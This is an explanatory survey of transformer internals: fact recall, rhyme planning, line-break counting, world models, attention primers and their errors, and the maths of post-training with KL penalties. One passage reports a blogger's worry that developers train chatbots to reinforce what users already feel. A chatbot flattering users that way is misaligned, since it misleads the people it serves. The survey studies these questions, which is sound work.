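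A typical token activated between 10 and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the layer as a whole was not the top word for any single neuron. The prediction comes from adding up hundreds of small contributions, and later layers adjust the sum.

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares such neurons with the features found by a newer tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that researchers train to split a model's vectors into features meant to be easier to interpret than neurons. The features turned out to be only slightly easier to interpret.

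### From Poland to Warsaw

Feed-forward layers also help a model recall facts. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, traced one such recall through the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium. The prompt gave Mogadishu as the capital of Somalia and then asked for the capital of Poland. After each layer, they applied the model's final output step to the unfinished vector to see which word the model would have predicted at that point. The top word was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 onward.

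The change came from the vector that the feed-forward layer added at layer 19. Merullo and colleagues saved this vector and used it to replace the feed-forward output in layers 18 to 23 while the model processed a meaningless text, "table mug free China", repeated several times. The model now favoured "Beijing", although nothing in the text concerns capitals. The saved vector therefore worked more like an instruction to go from a country to its capital than like the word "Warsaw" itself.

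The method worked only some of the time. Across all the countries tested, the right capital rose from about tenth place to third on average and came first in 21% of cases. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect. A similar vector for capitalizing words put the right answer first in 54% of cases, and one for the past tense did so in 8%. The method failed on relations where several things share one answer, such as countries with the same official language. In GPT-J, a larger model, it worked well only for capitalization.

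Merullo and colleagues removed the feed-forward layers in blocks, starting from the top of the network, rather than disabling layer 19 alone. They compared two kinds of question. In one, the model had to produce something that wasn't in the prompt, such as "Brown" with a capital when the prompt contained only "brown". In the other, it could copy the answer directly from the prompt. When they removed 24 feed-forward layers from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, accuracy fell by 73%, to 1%, on the first kind and by 17% on the second.

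The same held for capitals. If the prompt already stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, "Warsaw" ranked first at layer 16 without "Poland" ranking first at an earlier layer, and removing the upper feed-forward layers did much less harm. This fits the idea that attention copies from the text and feed-forward layers supply what the text lacks. The experiment can't fully establish that, because copying is an easier task and may survive damage better for that reason alone.

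### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Everything described so far is consistent with a model that only detects patterns in the preceding text and computes the next word from them. Rhyming poetry is a good test of whether a model also plans ahead, because the last word of a line limits what can sensibly come before it. A model could write the line freely and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write the line to lead up to it.

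Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and published the results on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They examined the model's activity using a separately trained network that breaks it down into 30 million features.

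Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token, before the model had written any of the second line, though the researchers had expected it to improvise. Features for the sound of "it" had activated these word features. The "rabbit" features also promoted phrases of comparison, which helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line.

When Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed "rabbit" at the newline, the model tended to write a different line, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, the model became likely to end on "green", although it doesn't rhyme. Making the same change at any other token had no effect. In 25 further poems, the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, and it wrote the rest of the line to fit. For example, a poem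 about moonlight continued with "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is strong evidence for planning in that model, because changing the plan changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. How often the model plans is less clear. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined and tested the effect of position in only one poem.

Next-token training can produce this behaviour even though each prediction covers only one token. Later tokens attend to the newline, so when the model predicts the end of the line badly, the correction passes back through attention and also changes what the model computes at the newline. The model can therefore learn to store information there that helps it predict words several positions later.

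### Rhyme and grammar in open models

Outsiders can't repeat the Claude experiment, because Anthropic hasn't released the model or the feature network. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, designed a simpler test and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. To steer a model from rhymes in "-ick" to rhymes in "-ain", they computed

1.5 × (average vector for lines ending in "-ain" − average vector for lines ending in "-ick")

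and added the result to a single token at the end of the first line. In most models, the second line then had the new rhyme about as often as it normally had the right one. Gemma 2 9B followed a first line ending in "brick" with a house that stood for years, "enduring every trick". With steering, it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

A changed rhyme alone doesn't prove that the model planned it. Any model has to get the rhyme from the last word of the first line, so altering that word would change the rhyme even in a model that doesn't plan ahead. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested the words between the two rhymes. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second lines did lead up to their rhymes.

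They found a similar effect with "a" and "an". When they steered a model at a question mark, away from an answer such as "eye" and towards one such as "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before the noun.

In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads carried most of the rhyme information. Both attend to the last word of the first line and to the newline after it. Maar and colleagues ran the model without steering but replaced these two heads' outputs with those from a steered run. This reproduced between 59 and 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. Feed-forward layers then turned the heads' output into specific words. Attention thus carries a plan to the end of the line, just as it carries the plural of "keys" to the verb.

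*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if an internal representation of a future word causes both that word and earlier words that prepare for it. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", but it would produce "is" next anyway, so this doesn't count as planning.

Researchers tested five Qwen3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, always produced "a". The largest, with 14 billion, produced "an" in over 80% of the cases that required it. Features for "accountant" were active before the model produced the article, and switching them off made "an" less likely.

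Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. The Qwen3 models mostly wrote the second line without a plan, then attended back to the first line near the end to pick up the rhyme. Steering the 14-billion-parameter model toward a new rhyme worked about 40% of the time, while the model normally rhymed 60% of the time. But the steered lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did. These results are hard to reconcile with Maar and colleagues' description of planning as universal. The difference is probably due in part to the tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place while the model chose the last word, and with that much help a model may find a rhyme for almost any line.

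The newline seems to matter only in some models. Maar and colleagues could strongly steer the output from it in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B but not in the others. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the Claude result in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and didn't find it. Adding "around" at the newline made Gemma 2 2B begin the next line with that word in 703 of 720 samples, but it didn't change the poem's rhyme. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out".

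Jacopin also replaced everything the model had computed at the newline with the vectors from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The rhyme switched in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He takes this as limiting how far the Claude finding extends, not as refuting it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise concludes that a planning site forms only at certain scales and in certain architectures, and that a model can strongly represent the coming rhyme without having such a site.

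### Counting characters to break a line

Some texts, such as old emails and source code, have a maximum line width. To continue one correctly, a model must predict a newline whenever the next word won't fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters, one line reads "dedicated to the proposition that all". It has 37 characters, and adding a space and "men" would make 41, so the line has to end there. The model receives only tokens, with no character counts and no stated width limit.

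Attention heads in the first two layers add up the lengths of the tokens since the last newline to get a running count of characters. The model represents this count as a position along a curve, with overlapping features that each cover a range, such as 35 to 55 characters.

Next, other heads compare the count with the width of the previous lines, which the model has stored at their newline tokens. In one of these heads, the query for a given count best matches the key for a slightly greater width, so the head attends to an earlier newline only when the current line is nearly full. One such head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several with different offsets can together.

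Finally, the model combines the space left on the line with the length of the word it is about to write. In one prompt with a limit of 50 characters, the line had reached 42, leaving eight. The next word was "aluminum", which needed ten with its space and full stop. The features for "aluminum" helped cause a newline, so the model had in effect chosen the word before deciding to start a new line.

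Interventions support this account. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the count at the end of that line with the average representation of a different count, they changed whether the model predicted a newline. Removing the count made the model worse at predicting newlines but hardly affected its predictions of other tokens.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) mentions that researchers found neurons tracking line length in recurrent networks around 2015. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows how the ability develops in a small transformer trained only on this task. Accurate line breaks appear suddenly, at the same time as the curve that represents the count. Early in training, removing the part of the vector that later holds the count makes no difference.

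A feature that responds to 35 to 55 characters is a kind of pattern detector, but that term explains little about the calculation such features perform together. The model uses them to keep a count, subtract it from a width and compare the result with the length of a word.

### Board positions

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues looked for something much richer than a single number such as a line count. They trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on games of the board game Othello written as sequences of square names, without showing it a board or the rules. In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a program needs the current position to know which moves are allowed. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal in only about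 0.01% of cases.

The researchers then trained small separate networks, called probes, to read the state of each square from the model's vectors. The probes were wrong for only 1.7% of squares, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, give the example of block letters thrown into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use that information.

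Li and colleagues therefore altered the vectors so that the probes read a disc as the other colour. The model's predictions changed to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for positions that no real game could reach. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the representation was simpler than it had seemed. The model represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, and each of these corresponds to a direction in its vectors.

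Othello-GPT shows that next-token training can produce a model that tracks a hidden state and uses it. But it was trained on a single closed game with exact rules, where such a state is unusually useful, so we can learn little from it about how completely a chatbot represents something like a city or a company.

### Good directions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa and colleagues found the opposite in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi trips in New York. The models almost always proposed legal turns and usually found a valid route between two points. A model that had learned the street map should also allow the same continuations after any two routes to the same corner, and should distinguish routes to different corners. The models often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map that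 best fitted a model's routes, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them crossing over others at impossible angles.

The faulty map mattered when the model had to take a detour. Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. When they did this at 1% of turns, the share of valid trips fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds for a model trained on shortest routes. A model trained on random routes did much better, probably because its training data covered far more of the ways to reach and leave each corner.

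In Othello, a model trained on random games passed the same tests, but one trained on championship games, which cover far fewer positions, failed them. A network can therefore predict the next token accurately whether it has a coherent internal model or a patchwork that works only on familiar inputs. The training data seem to strongly influence which one develops.

### Errors that follow how common an answer is

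How accurately GPT-4 follows a rule can depend on how common the right answer is. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked it to decode a simple cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. It got 51% right when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one, though the rule and the amount of work were the same. A model that followed the rule exactly would have done equally well on both. GPT-4 also did better with a shift of 13, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts.

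One would expect these errors from a system trained to predict text. When a letter is uncertain, favoring the more common word lowers the system's loss on average. In a cipher, this produces a plausible but wrong answer.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason in writing before it answers. It did far better overall, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from about 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote longer reasoning for the unlikely ones. The effect was therefore weaker but still present after the first generation of reasoning training. Models have improved so much since then that these percentages can't be used to estimate the size of the effect in late 2026.

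### A planning task that defeats next-token training

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024), Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan built a task on which the usual form of training fails outright. The model receives a map of linked points, with several arms leading away from a centre. The links appear in random order, and the model must write the path from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Only the first step is difficult, because the model must find out which arm leads to the goal. After that, each point has just one link outwards.

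In ordinary training, the model sees the correct earlier tokens at every position, even those it would have got wrong. From the second step on, it can therefore look up the one link that leads onwards from the latest point and ignore the goal. This shortcut soon brings the loss at those positions close to zero, after which the model learns nothing about the search from them. It then has to learn the whole search from a single token, the first step. The models failed to do this, and when they had to write the path themselves, they picked an arm at random, so with five arms they were right about one time in five. This happened in transformers and in a recurrent design, and in a pretrained GPT-2 as well as in models trained from scratch.

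Small changes to the training made the task solvable. Training the model to write the path backwards from the goal makes every step a simple lookup. Training it to produce the whole path without seeing the correct earlier tokens also worked in some cases. Transformers can therefore represent the solution, and the failure came from how the models were learning. The failure also depends on the model having to answer at once, because a model that reasons in writing can trace the links back from the goal before it gives the path.

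Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the same weakness may explain why the Qwen3 models they studied plan so little. If a model in training fails to prepare for "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the next prediction follows the correct word. In reinforcement learning, where a model trains on text it has written, a badly chosen word stays in the text and can spoil everything after it. They expect this to put more pressure on models to plan, but they did not test it.

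## How introductory accounts explain attention, and where they mislead

Many people first learn about attention from a blog post, a video or a magazine article. The best-known ones explain the basic calculation well. But several use examples from a translation system or an invented model, and some of their statements aren't true of the models behind chatbots.

### The primers and their examples

*The Illustrated Transformer* (Alammar, 2018) explains the calculation in six steps, from multiplying a word's vector by three matrices to adding up the weighted values. Its main example is "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired", in which a head connects "it" with "animal". The post describes the 2017 translation system, so its account of word order is out of date for most current models. Alammar's later, expanded version, published as a book chapter, covers rotary position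 encoding.

Lee and Trott's 2023 primer, *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon*, compares attention to a matchmaking service. Each word has one checklist of what it is looking for (the query) and another of its own characteristics (the key), and the network transfers information when two checklists match. In "John wants his bank to cash the", the query of "his" matches the key of "John". The comparison shows clearly why a word needs both a query and a key. It conveys less clearly that a match goes only one way, and that an attention head spreads its weight over all the words it can use instead of picking a single partner.

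The YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown treats vectors as points in space that attention moves. *Attention in transformers, step-by-step* (Sanderson and Sun, 2024), the written version of one of its lessons, uses the phrase "A fluffy blue creature roamed the verdant forest". A head moves the vector of "creature" towards a point representing a fluffy blue creature. "Eiffel" moves the vector of "tower" closer to Paris and to things made of iron, and "miniature" moves it away from large things. Sanderson and Sun slip in writing that "fluffy" attends to "creature". By the usual convention, the word with the query does the attending, so "creature" attends to "fluffy".

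Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (April 2022) covers research by Elhage, Olsson and colleagues on small transformers. In its example, "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor" should continue with "Smith". A model with one layer of attention can predict this if it has learned to look for a common name after "Doctor" and repeat it. This method fails for an invented name such as "Gigamuru", which requires an induction head and therefore a second layer. The example clearly shows why layers matter, although a real model would probably split "Gigamuru" into several tokens and copy them one by one.

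The fifth primer, *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), is an interactive website that runs GPT-2 in the reader's browser. Readers can type their own text, open any attention head and follow its scores through scaling, masking and softmax. They can also change the temperature, a number that divides the model's next-token scores before the final softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. In one example, raising the temperature lowers the probability of the leading word, "visualize", from 73% to 22%, only just above the next four candidates. The attention weights stay the same, because temperature affects only this last step. By March 2026, more than 563,000 people had used the tool, according to Georgia Tech (2026), where most of its developers work.

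Cho and colleagues also tested how much people learn from such material. They divided 90 people with little knowledge of generative AI into three equal groups, which studied the tool, 3Blue1Brown's videos or a post by Alammar about GPT-2. On seven multiple-choice questions, the tool's users averaged 73.3% correct, significantly more than either of the other groups. The video viewers rated their own understanding about as highly as the tool's users rated theirs, but scored no better than the blog readers. Cho and colleagues suggest that a coherent story can make people feel they understand without helping them recall the details.

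The quiz came straight after the study session, so it measured short-term learning. It covered basics, such as what queries, keys and values do, so a person could get full marks while still believing most of the statements discussed below.

### When the clue comes after the word

Alammar's picture of "it" and "animal" comes from an encoder, the half of the 2017 transformer that processes the input sentence. An encoder has no causal mask, so each word can draw on the words after it as well as those before. *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), the Google blog post announcing the design, had already used the example with two endings, one in which the animal was too tired and one in which the street was too wide. In French, "it" is "il" for the animal and "elle" for the street, and the model translated both correctly. At "it", one of the eight heads near the top of the encoder put more weight on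 the noun the model chose.

A chatbot's model can't do this at "it". The two sentences share their first ten words, "The animal didn't cross the street because it was too", and with a causal mask the vectors at those positions are the same for both endings in every layer. A head at "it" may still give the most weight to "animal", perhaps because it is the subject of the sentence, but that weight will be the same when the last word is "wide". The head also can't attend to "tired", as a second head in Alammar's picture does, because that word comes later.

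Because the mask blocks attention to later words, the model can distinguish the sentences only from the eleventh word onwards. Heads at "tired" can attend to "it" and to both nouns, and the vector at that position can then record that the animal is tired. If a user asks for a French translation, the whole English sentence comes before the first French word, so the model can still choose the right pronoun.

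The same applies to "John wants his bank to cash the". In Lee and Trott's diagram of a two-layer model, the second layer establishes that "his" refers to John and that "bank" means a financial institution. A model with a mask can do the first because "John" comes before "his". But the vector at "bank" can use only "John wants his", not "cash", which comes two words later. Those three words do make an institution more likely, since few people own a riverbank. The vector at "the", from which the model predicts the next word, can draw on both "bank" and "cash", so predicting "check" is no harder than the diagram suggests. Lee and Trott say that their diagram is hypothetical and that readers shouldn't take its details too seriously.

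Some examples suit a left-to-right model better. *Attention, Transformers, and Large Language Models*, a set of university lecture slides by Ji, Li and Gui, uses "I swam across the river to get to the other bank", where both clues, "swam" and "river", come before "bank". In Uszkoreit's version, "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", the clue comes at the end, so the example needs an encoder. Two more examples in the table come from 3Blue1Brown. *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs*, the video before the attention lesson, uses "a fashion model". The lesson's opening phrases include "One mole of carbon dioxide", according to *Attention in Transformers, Step-by-Step*, another write-up of the lesson.

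| Example | Word | Clue | Can a left-to-right model use the clue at that word? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal didn't cross the street because it was too tired | it | tired | No |
| John wants his bank to cash the | his | John | Yes |
| John wants his bank to cash the | bank | cash | No |
| I arrived at the bank after crossing the river | bank | river | No |
| I swam across the river to get to the other bank | bank | swam, river | Yes |
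| A fluffy blue creature | creature | fluffy, blue | Yes |
| A fashion model | model | fashion | Yes |
| One mole of carbon dioxide | mole | carbon dioxide | No |

The "creature" example works because English usually puts adjectives before nouns. In French, "bleue" would come after "créature", so the model could combine the two meanings only at the adjective or later.

The difference is larger in long texts. Lee and Trott imagine a 1,000-word story in which the vector for John records that he is married to Cheryl, comes from Minnesota and is looking for his wallet. But a model has a separate vector for every occurrence of "John", and the first contains nothing from later in the story. Sanderson and Sun write that "wizard" anywhere in a passage can show that "Harry" means Harry Potter, but in a chatbot's model, "wizard" can affect the vector at "Harry" only if it comes before "Harry".

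Sanderson and Sun correctly explain that the mask stops later words from revealing the answers during training. They add that it matters less when the model runs as a chatbot. That is true for the newest token, which has nothing after it, but the model still applies the mask to every token of a prompt. The preceding video also misleadingly describes vectors passing information "back and forth", when in this kind of model information only moves from earlier tokens to later ones.

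### Does each head have one job?

Lee and Trott write that each attention head performs a different task. One might match pronouns with nouns, another distinguish the meanings of words like "bank", and a third link two-word phrases such as "Joe Biden". But they add that any of these tasks could easily take several heads.

Some heads have a recognizable main function, such as copying "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John, but most heads in Oskin's census of Mistral-7B mixed several operations.

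Sanderson and Sun are more careful on this point. They tell readers that their adjective head is made up and that real heads are much harder to interpret. They add that nobody knows what the head's query matrix would do with words that aren't nouns, and that the matrix may serve some other purpose at the same time. This caveat is useful to beginners because the same matrices process every token, so a head that moves information from adjectives to nouns also produces an output at "the" and at every comma.

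### Does a word attend mostly to itself?

The word at the current position doesn't always have the highest attention weight. Alammar writes that it "clearly" will, while adding that it is sometimes useful to attend to another word.

Ji and colleagues start with a simplified form of attention that has no learned matrices. The score between two words is the dot product of their vectors, so if all vectors have the same length, every word matches itself best. If the lengths differ, a word can match another word better than itself. For example, the vector (1, 0) scores 1 with itself but 3 with (3, 1).

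In a real head, the learned matrices can make a word match itself well, badly or not at all. In the worked example, "door" gives far more weight to "keys" than to itself, and in Mistral-7B the current token gets only a small share of the weight. The exception is the first token of a text, which gives itself all the weight because it has no earlier tokens to attend to.

A word also has little need to attend to itself, because the residual stream already carries its information. Alammar describes this later in his post, as residual connections, but doesn't relate it to his remark about the highest weight.

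### Weights and importance

Sanderson and Sun introduce the scores as a measure of how relevant each word is to updating the meaning of another. That is a fair description within one head.

But a high weight doesn't show that a word matters to the model's prediction, and attention sinks are the clearest counterexample. Someone who opens a few heads in Transformer Explainer will probably often find most of the weight on the first word, whatever it is. The tool also shows one head at a time, and GPT-2 small has 144. Alammar's post has the same problem. One head's weights make a clear picture, but he notes that adding the others makes it harder to interpret.

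Uszkoreit's pair of sentences is better evidence than a single heat map. When he changed the ending, both the head's weights and the French pronoun changed, as they should if the head helps determine the pronoun. But he didn't alter the head, so other heads may have determined the pronoun while this one merely reflected the result.

### Access to the whole text

According to Uszkoreit, self-attention directly models the relationships between all the words in a sentence, "regardless of their respective position". Quanta Magazine reports a popular version of this idea, that transformers take in many words at once and immediately get an overall picture. These accounts can mislead readers into thinking that a model uses every part of a long text equally well.

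But Uszkoreit describes only what the design permits. How well a trained model uses a distant passage varies with the distance, the wording and the number of similar passages. In many recent models, most layers also don't have full attention.

Sanderson and Sun give the example of a mystery novel that ends with "Therefore the murderer was". To predict the name, the last vector must contain everything relevant from the whole book. The example illustrates well how much information attention may have to collect, but GPT-3, the model the lesson uses for its figures, could not have taken in a whole novel. *Transformers, the tech behind LLMs* gives GPT-3's context window as 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 English words, so only the last few pages would have fitted.

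A current model with a window of a million tokens can process the whole novel. It may still miss the evidence, because clues in a mystery rarely share any words with the final sentence, and the models Oskin tested get much worse at that kind of retrieval as distance increases. The video also misdescribes the context size, which is an upper limit, as a fixed number of vectors that the network always processes. The model can process a shorter text without filling the rest of the window.

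### The comparison with human attention

The word "attention" suggests that a model concentrates on something as a person does. A Quanta Magazine article notes that it is unclear whether "paying attention" is an accurate way to understand transformers, and quotes Martin Wattenberg of Harvard University, who guesses that the mechanism does "a whole lot of stuff that we don't know".

Human attention and transformer attention both select some information and give less weight to the rest. But people can concentrate on only a few things at a time, while a transformer runs all the heads in a layer at once. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a model with GPT-3's 9,216 heads would compute about 4.6 billion attention weights if every head used full attention. A head also has to distribute all its weight across the text, even when nothing there is relevant. A person who reaches "too wide" can go back and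 reconsider what "it" meant. The model never revises the vector at "it" and can only record the new reading at a later position.

The primers encourage the comparison by describing words that make checklists, nouns that ask whether there are any adjectives in front of them, and vectors that talk to each other. Lee and Trott explain that the network performs these steps, and that they describe words as acting only to show that a transformer works on individual words. This clarification is useful because the Georgia Tech researchers found that some people attribute human traits such as creativity to AI, while others describe it as working like magic.

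### Better short wordings

Most of these statements need only a small change:

| Common statement | More accurate wording |
|---|---|
| "It" attends to "animal" | In a translation encoder, which uses the whole sentence, one head at "it" gave much of its weight to "animal". |
| "Bank" gets its meaning from the words around it | In a chatbot's model, the vector at "bank" depends only on "bank" and the words before it. |
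| Each head has one job | Each head has its own weights. Some have a clear main function, but most do several things. |
| A word attends most to itself | A word can attend to itself, but often gives more weight to others. |
| A high weight means that a word is important | A weight is a word's share in the output of one head. |
| The model sees all the text equally well | Full attention can reach any earlier word in the window, but the model uses some much more reliably than others. |
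| The model pays attention as a person does | Attention is a weighted average, which every head computes for every word. |

A correct explanation of attention can still be short:

A transformer represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens, near or far, to every token's list. An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each earlier one. The head outputs a weighted average of the values, with more weight on tokens whose keys better match the query. The model adds the outputs of all the heads to the current token's list. Training sets the matrices used to compute the queries, keys and values, but the weights in the average depend on the text. Attention uses only the current and earlier tokens, so a clue that follows a word affects only the calculations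 for the clue itself and later tokens.

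## Is "next-word predictor" an accurate description?

The phrase "next-word predictor" can describe a model's output, its training or its internal calculations. Applied to the output, it means that the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Applied to training, it means that the model learned by predicting existing text. Applied to the calculations, it means that the model only guesses which words are likely, without working anything out. Many arguments about AI draw conclusions about the calculations from facts about the output or the training, which are easy to establish.

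That conclusion needs evidence from inside the models, and much of that evidence goes against it. A model that chooses a rhyme before writing the line, or compares a character count with a line width, is working something out, even though its output is a probability for the next token.

### Any text can come out one token at a time

The chain rule, which multiplies next-token probabilities to get the probability of a whole text, also works in reverse. For any distribution over whole texts, one can calculate next-token probabilities that reproduce it exactly:

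P(w | opening) = P(texts that start with the opening and then w) / P(texts that start with the opening)

Suppose a writer always composes a complete sentence in her head before writing it down. She writes "The door is open" 50% of the time, "The door was locked" 30% and "A door was open" 20%. A program can imitate her by starting with "The" at a probability of 0.8 and "A" at 0.2. After "The door", it gives "is" a probability of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and "was" 0.375. The program then writes "The door is open" with a probability of 0.8 × 1 × 0.625 × 1 = 0.5, just as she does. Someone who saw only the sentences couldn't tell which of the two had planned them.

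The same holds for contracts, sonnets and proofs. A system that always writes the same correct proof gives each token of that proof a probability of 1. So producing a distribution over the next token doesn't limit what a model can write.

The real limits on next-word prediction come from computation. The chain rule guarantees that suitable next-word probabilities exist, but a given network may not be able to calculate them. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, so it may fail if the first word of an answer depends on a long search. Writing out intermediate steps helps because each extra token gives the model another pass through all its layers, and later tokens can attend to the results.

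"Prediction" is also an odd word for what a model does when it writes. During training, the text already contains the next token, so the model's prediction can be checked against it. When the model writes a reply, no next token exists yet, and the model's probabilities determine how likely each token is to be chosen.

### Training beyond existing text

Base models, which are trained only to predict existing text, behave quite differently from chatbots. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (The Argument, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper tested the base version of GPT-2. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued with an invented story about a president who resigned, instead of naming Rutherford B. Hayes. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it continued the text with a passage about a Mrs. Taylor and her old documents. Piper notes that GPT-2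 is a very weak model, but a stronger predictor could also fail to answer, because in existing text a question is often followed by something other than an answer.

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which usually starts with examples of instructions and good replies. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now the text shows how an assistant should behave.

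Further training uses rewards. In training on human preferences, people compare several replies to the same request and choose the best. A second network learns to predict their choices, and its score becomes the reward. In training on checked answers, a program gives the reward, for instance when code passes its tests or a maths answer is correct. In both cases, the model writes whole replies, which nobody needs to have written before, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely.

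Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if a model were trained only to maximize the reward, its best strategy would be to give the highest-reward reply every time. A model rewarded for good poems would end up writing a single poem, even if the reward measured quality perfectly. Researchers have seen text become less fluent and less varied for this reason in translation, summarization and dialogue.

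Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. Training then maximizes

average reward − β × average of log(π / p)

Here p is the base model's probability for a reply, π is the new model's probability, and both averages are over the new model's replies. The average of log(π / p), called the KL divergence, is zero if the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a larger β keeps the new model closer to the base model but leaves training less room to increase the reward.

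This problem has an exact solution, which *EXACT* (2026) derives step by step. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. This is only possible if r − β log(π / p) is the same for every reply, where r is the reply's reward. Solving for π gives

π = p × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a base model gives a common wrong answer a probability of 0.7 and the right answer 0.3. The right answer earns a reward of 1, the wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.5. The right answer's probability is then proportional to 0.3 × e² = 2.22, while the wrong one's stays at 0.7. Dividing by their sum, 2.92, gives 0.76 for the right answer and 0.24 for the wrong one. The table compares this solution with staying at the base model and with always giving the right answer:

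| Probability of the right answer | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (base model) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.76 (best solution) | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

With β = 2, the right answer would rise only to 0.41, and with β = 0.2 it would reach 0.98.

The new probabilities no longer forecast existing text. If 70% of the people who wrote about this question got it wrong, then the base model's probability of 0.7 for the wrong answer was an accurate forecast of what they wrote. On such texts, the base model's average loss is 0.61 nats and the trained model's is 1.08, so the trained model predicts what people write less accurately, although it is better at answering the question.

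*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the same formula covers training on human preferences and training on checked answers, which differ only in where the reward comes from. The formula describes an ideal result that real training only approximates.

### Does post-training only shift the predictions?

In June 2025, Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models write "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. He argued that many people don't understand this and mistake mimicry for thought and feeling. In *AI and the man behind the curtain*, the blogger jsr6720 calls Harper's sentence an oversimplification that still captures the main point. The blogger also worries that developers train chatbots to reinforce what users already feel. If they do, the danger comes from post-training, which a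 description of statistical guessing leaves out.

Harper's sentence combines a fact about the model's output with a claim about the calculations that produce it. The model produces a probability for each possible next word, but this doesn't rule out thinking, just as the writer's sentences in the example above don't rule out planning.

Piper calls such statements "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for statements that are rarely technically false but always mislead. Her main argument is that predicting text is only the first stage of training, and that later stages make a model choose replies its creators would approve of. She adds that a chatbot can write deliberately surprising text on request, which would be strange if it could only produce the most likely word. This second argument is weaker, because surprising words are likely to follow a request for surprising text, so a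 good predictor would write them too.

One reader replied that models at every stage are next-token predictors, that fine-tuning "shifts the distribution of predictions", and that almost all of the information comes from the base model.

The reader is right about the output, and the formula partly supports the rest of the claim. It multiplies the base model's probabilities, so a reply to which the base model gives zero probability will still have zero probability after post-training. Chat models also use the same retrieval heads as their base models, which suggests that post-training builds largely on what the base model already has.

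But a "shift" can be any size. Suppose the base model gives a correct reply a probability of one in a million, and β is 0.05. The reward then multiplies the odds of that reply by e²⁰, about 485 million, and its probability rises to 99.8%. In practice, that probability would be hard to reach through training, because the model has to produce a reply before training can reward it. The example shows only that two models can behave in opposite ways even though one is a shifted version of the other.

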